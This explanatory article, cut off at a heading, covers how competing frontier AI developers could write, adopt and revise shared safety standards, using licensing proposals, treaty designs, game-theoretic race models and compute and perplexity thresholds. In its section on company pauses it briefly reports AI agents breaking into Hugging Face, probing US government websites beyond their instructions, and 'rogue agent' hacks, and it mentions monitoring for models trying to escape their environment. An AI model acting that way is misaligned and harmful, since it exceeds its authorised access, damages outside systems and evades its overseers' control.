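# How rival licensed AI developers could set and revise common safety standards

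## What a common safety standard is and how one comes into force

A common safety standard for frontier AI is a written rule that several competing developers must meet. It states what a developer must test and how, what result counts, and which safeguards must follow. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. As of December 2026, no international regime holds rival developers in different countries to one such rule, though researchers have proposed several. Much of the difficulty is deciding who writes the rule and who may change it once advances in AI have made it outdated.

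### Licences, and why there might be several licensees

A licence is permission that the holder, such as an airline, drug maker or bank, keeps only while it meets set conditions. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, identifies three stages of making a frontier model at which a government could require a licence: assembling the hardware, training the model and releasing it. For example, OpenAI trained ChatGPT in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could also cover all three stages with a single licence, or require a licence only for release and make it depend on how the developer had trained the model.

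Smith warns against controlling only the release of models, because a rival country could steal one from a badly secured data centre during training. Whatever the structure, Smith expects the conditions to cover information security, testing for dangerous abilities, and monitoring after release.

A developer that holds such a licence is a licensee. The main alternative to having several licensees is a single project that does all frontier training. Belfield (2024) explores both routes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. In the first, governments regulate their own companies, align their national rules and let an international agency monitor the result. In the second, the United States and its allies run frontier training jointly with industry. Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than rival corporate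 or national megaprojects.

A single project hardly needs a common standard. Its managers can settle a safety question in a meeting and change their minds a week later, with no competitors waiting to see whether they will face the same restriction. Several licensees need a written rule before a hard case arises. Laboratories that distrust each other must get comparable results from the same test, and each firm will judge a draft partly by how it affects the others. Having several developers makes a standard harder to set, but it also means that more than one team looks for failures and no one body has sole control of the most capable systems.

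The two arrangements are not always distinct. Smith cautions that sprawling licence conditions could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. The field is already small. Belfield expects frontier rules to concern five to ten companies worldwide, assuming that progress continues to depend on enormous data centres.

### One clause, taken apart

The following clause is invented, and its numbers are arbitrary.

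> A licensee that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations shall have it tested on fifty simulated company networks, to count how many the model can break into without human help. An accredited outside evaluator shall run the test with the model's refusals switched off, allowing ten attempts at each network. If the model breaks into ten or more networks, the licensee shall protect the model's weights to Security Level 4 before training continues. The licensee shall send the full results to its licensing authority within fourteen days. If the licensee fails to meet any of these duties, the authority shall suspend its licence to train.

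A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, and the total number in a training run measures the computing power, or compute, used to train the model. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Security Level 4 comes from a five-level scale by RAND, an American research organisation. Belfield places protection against a hostile state at the top of level four and at level five. Each part of the clause can be weakened without changing the others.

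| Piece | In the clause | A weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Count only the first phase of training and leave out later rounds |
| Measurement | Networks the model breaks into unaided | Correct answers to written questions about hacking |
| Threshold | Ten networks out of fifty | Thirty out of fifty |
| Test method | Outside evaluator, refusals off, ten attempts | The firm's own staff, refusals on, one attempt |
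| Required safeguard | Security Level 4 before training continues | "Appropriate" security before release |
| Evidence | Full results within fourteen days | A signed summary once a year |
| Consequence of failure | Suspension of the licence | A fine smaller than the cost of delay |

A threshold is the measured level at which a further duty begins, and this clause has two. The compute figure determines which models enter the scheme, and the score of ten networks determines when the extra security becomes compulsory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for models that may carry high risk. Such a threshold is practical because officials can count compute, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only after training or release.

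Stringency means how demanding a standard is. The table shows seven places where it can vary, though simple bargaining models treat it as a single number. Two governments could therefore agree on the headline threshold and still be far apart on the rest. The test method is easy to overlook, but Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts evaluators use can significantly alter how a system performs.

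The evidence a standard requires also determines who has to prove what. Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions. Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify stopping work on it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want the developer to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as firms in other high-risk industries must, though they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The invented clause is closer to Righetti's position, because the developer of a model that scores nine may proceed without further argument. A stricter clause could require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk stays below a set limit.

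### Principles, standards and binding rules

"Developers should stop criminals from using their models to attack computer networks" is a broad principle. Nearly every government could sign it, but an inspector couldn't say with confidence which developers had broken it. The 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development are similarly broad.

A technical standard specifies the fifty networks, the ten attempts and the score. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish these standards, and ISO has a joint subcommittee on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Compliance is voluntary unless a statute, treaty or licence condition requires it. That requirement can be a single line, such as "Licensees shall meet Standard 12."

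If legislators cite the 2026 edition of a standard, licensees keep running the 2026 test until legislators act again. If they cite the standard "as amended from time to time", the committee that amends it is in effect changing the law. A firm that has failed to get a statute softened may then have a better chance of persuading the committee to soften the standard.

Standards can also come into force with little legal backing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, whose rules against money laundering are followed by many states that are not full members because they see an advantage in doing so. The pressure is more direct in aviation, where states keep out flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel.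 The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary but linked to law, since companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

### From proposal to revision

A standard comes into force, and stays useful, through five steps: proposing, drafting, adopting, applying and revising. Different people can control each of them.

Someone has to propose the network-attack clause before anyone can debate its numbers, and the proposer decides which danger gets a number first. The proposer could be a licensee whose own model has begun breaking into test networks, a government laboratory, a scientific panel, or a state that has just suffered an attack.

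Drafting the standard means turning the concern into a test, which requires expertise that is in short supply. Smith observes that knowledge of machine learning is concentrated in industry and universities, with little in the US federal government. The drafting could be left to ISO's committees or given to the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. Scholefield and colleagues report researcher Kristina Fort's view that the institutes could work faster than ISO, even if some would see them as less legitimate.

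The text gains its authority when it is adopted. States could vote on it in a joint council, licensees could approve it in an industry body, or each national regulator could copy it into its own licence conditions. An industry vote binds only the firms that have agreed to accept it. If national regulators copy the text, each country can change the wording.

To apply the clause, evaluators would probably run the test, and national authorities would grant or suspend licences based on the score. Merlin Stein and co-authors, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, would let private auditors run tests that need only an ordinary user's access, but would reserve tests of critical risks that require looking inside the model for public bodies. Cloud companies could help by refusing to rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

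Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually misses models it was meant to cover. Legislators have tended to leave revising the threshold to officials. The AI Act gives this task to the EU's AI Office, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, gave it to the Secretary of Commerce. Proposals differ on how often revision is needed. Miotti and Wasil propose that states review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest that revisions might be needed every couple of months.

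### Three designs for an international body

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, outline an Advanced AI Governance Organization. It would set international standards for advanced models, help states put them into practice, and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could be as light as self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. It could also involve checking whether states adopt and enforce suitable laws, or inspecting large data centres under a system modelled on nuclear safeguards. They expect more intrusive monitoring to make agreement harder to reach.

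Ho and colleagues acknowledge that international standard-setting tends to be slow, while frontier AI develops quickly and unpredictably. The organisation might have to rely on faster expert bodies and expedited procedures, but they do not design those procedures. They also leave the membership unsettled. A small club of like-minded or frontier states could decide sooner, but it might find other countries harder to enlist later. They conclude that it is "unclear what institutional processes would satisfy the demands of legitimacy and effectiveness", which leaves drafting, voting and amendment almost entirely to whoever founds the body.

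Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, go further into the machinery. They wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. A framework convention is a treaty that fixes goals and procedures first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. Their safety protocol sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the world:

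- Systems of negligible risk need no common international restrictions.
- Systems of manageable risk require a licence, which national authorities may issue but only on common global standards.
- Systems of tolerable risk may exist only inside one joint international laboratory.
- Systems of unacceptable risk are off limits until better safety and control methods bring the risk down.

The plan therefore allows competing licensees at the lower level of danger and reserves the higher level for a joint laboratory with a monopoly. Cass-Beggs and colleagues fear that competing companies or countries would cut corners on safety at that higher level.

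The plan also divides rule-making among three bodies. A council of political representatives would set the risk tiers and amend the protocol. A scientific commission would judge which kinds of model belong in which tier, and update that judgement as evidence came in. An agency would write the licensing standards and accredit the national bodies that apply them. This split is attractive because politicians decide how much risk to accept, while scientists estimate how much risk a given system carries. Nuclear regulators set a similar limit on acceptable risk, typically requiring the chance of severe core damage to stay below one in 10,000 a year. Where scientists disagree about an AI system's risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have regulators rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates.

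That rule would give considerable power to whoever decides which estimates are reasonable. The plan includes no voting rule for the council. It does not specify whether the agency could adopt a standard without the council's approval, or what part the licensees would play in drafting. Cass-Beggs and colleagues present the scheme as preliminary.

After reviewing these and other plans, Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would set a compute threshold above which developers come under close oversight. National AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, and accredited private auditors could examine the developers' security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to make sure development paused. Scholefield and colleagues want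 both the United States and China to join, and, unlike several of the plans they review, their treaty would not exempt an international laboratory.

This treaty outline is the clearest of the three on revision: the institutes would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and change it. The outline leaves the starting figure open, and the proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The harder problem is how a network of national institutes would reach a single decision, because the outline offers no way to break the tie if the American institute found a model acceptable and its Chinese counterpart did not. China had no official institute when the outline was written, although five Chinese organisations shared similar functions. An institute might also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others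 would have to take its results on trust. Robert Trager and co-authors propose an international organisation that certifies whole jurisdictions, which would shift the burden to governments.

### What exists in December 2026

Binding law is national or regional. The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk", according to Scholefield and colleagues' early 2025 account. China has its own generative AI regulation. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is a binding treaty, but each country can decide how it applies to private companies, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out.

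In the United States, Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported on 14 September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner.

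The most prominent voluntary pledge is the White House accord on internal controls and independent audits, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Other efforts are still plans. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies intend to model the authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute announced on 12 October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that it would work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards. It said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

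## Why competitors want a common rule but disagree about how strict it should be

A developer that spends time and money on safety can lose business to a rival that doesn't. A rule that binds both removes that risk, so a developer may welcome it even if it requires precautions the developer wouldn't take alone. The two may still disagree about how strict the rule should be.

### Two developers and one dilemma

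Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each expect to earn $10 billion from their next model. Safeguards cost $3 billion. A developer that skips them reaches the market sooner and takes $4 billion from a rival that uses them. Skipping also makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident would hurt the whole industry, so each developer that skips imposes an expected loss of $3 billion on each firm, including itself. The table lists Alder's result first.

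| | Birch complies | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder complies | 7, 7 | 0, 11 |
| Alder skips | 11, 0 | 4, 4 |

If Birch complies, Alder gets 7 by complying and 11 by skipping (10 plus 4 taken from Birch, minus 3 for the added risk). If Birch skips, Alder gets 0 by complying and 4 by skipping. Skipping is therefore better for Alder whatever Birch does, and Birch faces the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both firms skip and get 4 each, although they would get 7 each if both complied. A binding rule with a penalty above 4 for skipping makes complying the better choice whatever the other firm does, which raises each firm's payoff from 4 to 7.

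In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that AI companies could be in this position. They expect market pressure for safety to be weak because customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, developers are often unsure themselves, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but regulation, liability and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause.

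Askell and colleagues also give a condition for cooperating without a binding rule. If Alder assigns probability *p* to Birch complying, Alder should comply when its average result, weighted by *p*, is better from complying than from skipping. In the example, complying gives 7*p* and skipping gives 11*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 7*p* + 4. Skipping is better by 4 at every value of *p*, even if Alder is certain that Birch will comply.

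Trust affects the decision once the payoffs change. Suppose customers punish a developer that skips alone, so that it earns 6 instead of 11. Alder should then comply if it is more than 80% confident that Birch will. Besides greater trust, Askell and colleagues list four changes that help: a larger gain from mutual compliance, a smaller loss for a firm that complies alone, a smaller gain from skipping alone, and a worse outcome when everyone skips. Repeated dealings also help, because a firm that cheats can expect retaliation later.

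The table counts only the two firms' payoffs, which would stay the same even if each skipper also imposed a loss of 20 on the public. Alder and Birch could therefore agree on a rule that was much too weak for everybody else.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest, in which several teams race to build transformative AI and only the first to finish wins. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

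A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. Each team then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se*, so the cut brings a gain of *εse*/*µ*. It also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

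*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*.

More rivals and greater enmity both reduce safety. Safety rises with *µ*, because skipping precautions gains little when skill decides the race. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the case *µ* = 2, where differences in skill can raise a score by up to twice as much as dropping every precaution would.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
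|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The surprising result is that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to move faster. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety only as far as it must to stay ahead of the team in second place, so the race is more dangerous when the lead is small. A licensing standard that makes developers publish test scores also shows them how close their rivals are, so it could make the race more dangerous if safeguards remain voluntary.

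The model is deliberately simple, with one race, one prize and no income along the way. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no finishing line, and that in many markets later entrants overtake the pioneers. They say their own argument is about pessimistic scenarios in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

The model also makes the simplifying assumption that precautions hurt a team only by setting it back in the race. If a rule held every team to complete safety, the most capable team would still win, the risk of disaster would vanish, and no team would be worse off, so all of them could accept the strictest possible rule. Real developers disagree partly because compliance is a heavier burden for some than for others.

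### How the dilemma becomes a bargain

Suppose that full safeguards still cost Alder 3 but cost Birch 5. Birch might rent its data centres and have less control over their security, or it might publish its models' weights, which makes safeguards hard to maintain after release. If both firms comply, Birch gets 5, which is more than the 4 it would get with no rule, so it still accepts. If its cost rises to 7, it gets only 3 under the rule and refuses. Birch breaks even at a cost of 6, which equals its loss when both firms skip safeguards.

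The two firms could also consider a lighter rule. Suppose it costs each of them half as much as the full rule and removes two-thirds of the risk.

| | No rule | Light rule | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, full cost 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Birch, full cost 5 | 4 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Birch, full cost 7 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |

Alder wants the full rule. Birch prefers the light rule at either cost. At a cost of 5, it would accept the full rule rather than have none, but at 7 it would rather have no rule. Both firms still have an interest in having some rule, but moving from the light rule to the full one helps Alder and hurts Birch. If both must consent, Birch can hold out for the light rule, though a different voting rule might prevent this.

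Alder could also help Birch in return for its agreement, for example by sharing its security software. If the only choice is between the full rule and none, Alder gains 3 from the rule and Birch, whose cost is 7, loses 1. Any help worth between 1 and 3 would leave both better off.

Firms with identical costs can still disagree about a rule if they judge the danger differently. If Birch puts the expected loss from each firm that skips safeguards at 1 instead of 3, it expects a payoff of 8 without a rule and 7 with the full rule, so it has no reason to sign. A firm that puts the loss from its own skipping above 7 will pay for safeguards whatever its rival does. That threshold is the 3 it would save on safeguards plus the 4 at stake in business. New evidence of danger can therefore change a firm's position even when the rule's text and cost stay the same.

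### When a firm wants the stricter rule

A rule may also move business between firms that both obey it. If compliance delays Birch by six months and Alder by one, some of Birch's customers will go to Alder. Suppose those customers are worth 4 to Alder and the safeguards reduce no risk. Alder would get 10 − 3 − 6 + 4 = 5, compared with 4 if there were no rule. A firm gains from a rule that reduces no risk whenever the business it wins is worth more than its own cost of complying.

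Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy in their 1983 paper "Raising Rivals' Costs". They showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, provided the market price rises by more than its average cost. Oliver Williamson had made a similar argument about American coal in *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (1968). Large mechanised mining companies could benefit from a high industry-wide wage because small mines needed more workers per ton.

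Frontier AI offers similar openings. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that watches models for attempts to break out of their environment or steal data. It uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If a standard required such monitoring, OpenAI would already be paying for it, while a rival without it would face a new expense and months of engineering. OpenAI could sincerely believe the monitoring was necessary and still gain from the requirement, so its support would be weak evidence that the rule was worth having. A regulator would learn more by measuring how much harm the monitoring prevented and testing whether a cheaper method worked as well.

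Economists have studied a related question using models of minimum quality standards, which ban products below a certain quality. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) assumes that sellers know the quality of their own work while buyers know only the average. Buyers pay a price that reflects the average, so the best sellers, who have better options elsewhere, leave the market. A minimum standard removes the worst sellers and can draw some of the best ones back, but it also reduces the number of sellers. Leland found that standards are most likely to help when good quality costs little to provide and when buyers care a lot about quality, keep buying when prices rise, and place little value on poor service. An industry that sets its own standard may set it too high or too low, but Leland saw more reason to expect it to be too high, because shutting out competitors raises prices.

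Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) assumes that buyers can see quality. Two firms choose their quality levels and then compete on price. Without a standard, they choose very different quality levels to avoid a price war. A minimum standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve. The higher-quality firm also improves, but by less, because further gains are expensive. The products become more alike, so price competition intensifies and buyers benefit. The higher-quality firm loses profit, while the other may gain if the standard is mild. But Tommaso Valletti's *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2000) shows that a standard lowers total welfare when firms choose how much to produce instead of what price to charge, which may better describe AI companies that are short of computing power.

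Of the two main models, Leland's predicts that a developer with a reputation for safety would want a high standard that keeps others out, while Ronnen's predicts that it would resist a standard that made its rivals look almost as safe. Neither model includes harm to outsiders, so both are more useful for predicting who will support a standard than for deciding how strict it should be. Together with the dilemma above, they suggest that established licensees will be tempted to ask for strict entry requirements and lenient limits on their own speed.

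### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' own safety policies provide a partial test of the theory. If developers fear being undercut, they should hesitate to promise safeguards unconditionally. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Any adjustment would require OpenAI to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

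In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI began the rewrite because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a larger change. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the company promised not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards, but kept the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In Version 3.0, released in February, Anthropic (2026) dropped that promise and committed to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments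 if competitors are blazing ahead". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the main change was that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), in effect from July, includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

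These clauses fit the dilemma well, but they could either weaken or support cooperation. If Alder promises to comply only as long as Birch does, and both face the same choice with every new model, Birch can gain 4 by failing to comply once but then loses 3 in each later round. That threat might keep Birch compliant. It works less well with ten developers, because one reckless release could give all the others an excuse to stop complying. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow this decline in standards but not necessarily stop it.

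*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, warned that other companies might treat the February change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still preferred honesty about Anthropic's constraints to promises that the company would not keep in practice.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

In the simple dilemma, no developer slows down alone, yet OpenAI did so twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. About two weeks later, Anthropic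 paused some of its own training after hacks by rogue agents, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

OpenAI's second pause began in late September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a post calling for shared limits on AI capability that the company had paused "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that cautious laboratories need shared rules so that they don't fall behind.

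That statement is evidence that OpenAI's leaders see the trade-off in the example. It is weaker evidence of the trade-off's size, because they gave no figure for lost revenue, customers or time and were arguing for rules that would bind their rivals. The pauses fit the version of the example in which a firm raises its estimate of the damage its own skipping could do. After two embarrassing incidents, stopping may have been in OpenAI's interest even while competitors kept training.

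Competition between states adds another obstacle. Condon reported that President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot". In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, a large lead allows the front-runner to take more precautions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in an essay quoted by ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), writing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

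### The case for a race to the top

Amodei (2026) also believes that competition can raise safety levels through a "Race to the Top", described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The idea is that a company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it, and some job candidates choose the company for that reason. Anthropic asks those recruits to give this reason to the employers they turned down. According to Amodei, the other companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure.

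In the example, this would mean that a developer loses skilled staff by skipping. If Alder complies, Birch gains 4 by skipping, so the loss of staff has to outweigh that gain to change Birch's choice. That could happen when researchers care strongly about a practice and can see which firms follow it. It is less likely when the practice is hidden or causes months of delay. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also sees a tension in the strategy, because a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but its lead speeds up the whole field.

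Some evidence supports the idea. AiNews reported that Anthropic counts the spread of comparable safety frameworks among other frontier laboratories as a success of its original policy. A clearer case began in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

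Anthropic's example seems to have influenced OpenAI somewhat, though other pressures pushed in the same direction. OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling the White House accord, which it had signed after Altman's pledge. The shared frameworks are also hard to credit to one company, since the EU and California now have their own requirements for frontier developers. Amodei's account of recruitment is first-hand, but he has a stake in the strategy, and the essay includes no count of the practices that rivals adopted or ignored.

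Measures that slow a developer down are a harder test of whether it will act without a binding rule. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay was not a response to a particular incident. It shows that a developer will sometimes slow down voluntarily, but it is too recent to tell whether rivals will follow.

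Amodei relies on coordination as well as example for the most demanding steps. In his September essay, the evaluators were the only measure Anthropic would adopt on its own. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry, with government help for the parts that might be legally difficult, and a further step would need coordination between countries.

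## What the standard measures and where it draws the line

A shared limit on AI progress needs a measure that rival developers can all use. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, a model's skill at predicting text, its results on tests of dangerous abilities, and a written argument that the developer has the risks under control. A limit based on any of these would stop some developers sooner than others.

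### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That model falls between the two best-known legal thresholds, the EU's 10²⁵ operations and the 10²⁶ in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold can still try to persuade the European Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. California places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws count operations from later rounds of training as well as the first.

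Compute is the easiest of the four quantities to compare across rivals and borders. A cloud company can check a developer's figure against how many chips the developer rented and for how long. The main way around a compute threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability, but its training total stays low unless the rule also counts the compute behind those answers.

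Better algorithms can also make a fixed compute threshold outdated within a few years. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, far below California's threshold. After a fourth year, it would take fewer operations than the EU's threshold as well.

The training total also excludes computation at the time of use, when a user can let a model reason for longer or try again. If a model breaks into a certain network on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in fifty, but the extra attempts don't change its training total.

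### Perplexity, with a small calculation

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, perplexity, on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques used in modern AI systems mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before after this first phase, called pretraining.

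Suppose a model reads a line of code four tokens long. Before each token appears, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The tokens that actually come next had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over those four probabilities:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04

Perplexity is *e* to that power, or about 2.8, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction, and a model that correctly predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss", or just "loss".

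A limit on loss solves part of the problem with a limit on compute, because more efficient pretraining may lower a developer's loss without raising its compute. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, gave this as a reason to think perplexity is a much better guide than compute. Mowshowitz quotes the comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

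### What OpenAI published

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. When the loss reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these losses are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

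The loss fell unevenly between those points. Mowshowitz points out on Don't Worry About the Vase that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, mainly through later training and the shift to models that reason before they answer, but a regulator watching only the loss would have seen almost no progress. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the loss then fell sharply up to GPT-6.2.

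*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Scores are hard to compare between laboratories, they are not tied to tests that a developer could act on, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. The philosopher Toby Ord also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it. OpenAI concedes that its set of unseen code is small.

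Losses are hard to compare across developers partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. For example, one developer's software might split a line of code into 30 tokens and another's into 24. If both models give the whole line the same probability, with a total −ln *p* of 24, the first developer reports a loss of 24/30 = 0.8 and the second reports 24/24 = 1.0, although their models predict the line equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the developers would still have to use the same text, and OpenAI's test text is its own private code.

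Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a reasonable third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. That party would also need access to the raw pretrained models, which the leading companies seldom release.

### Anthropic's reply

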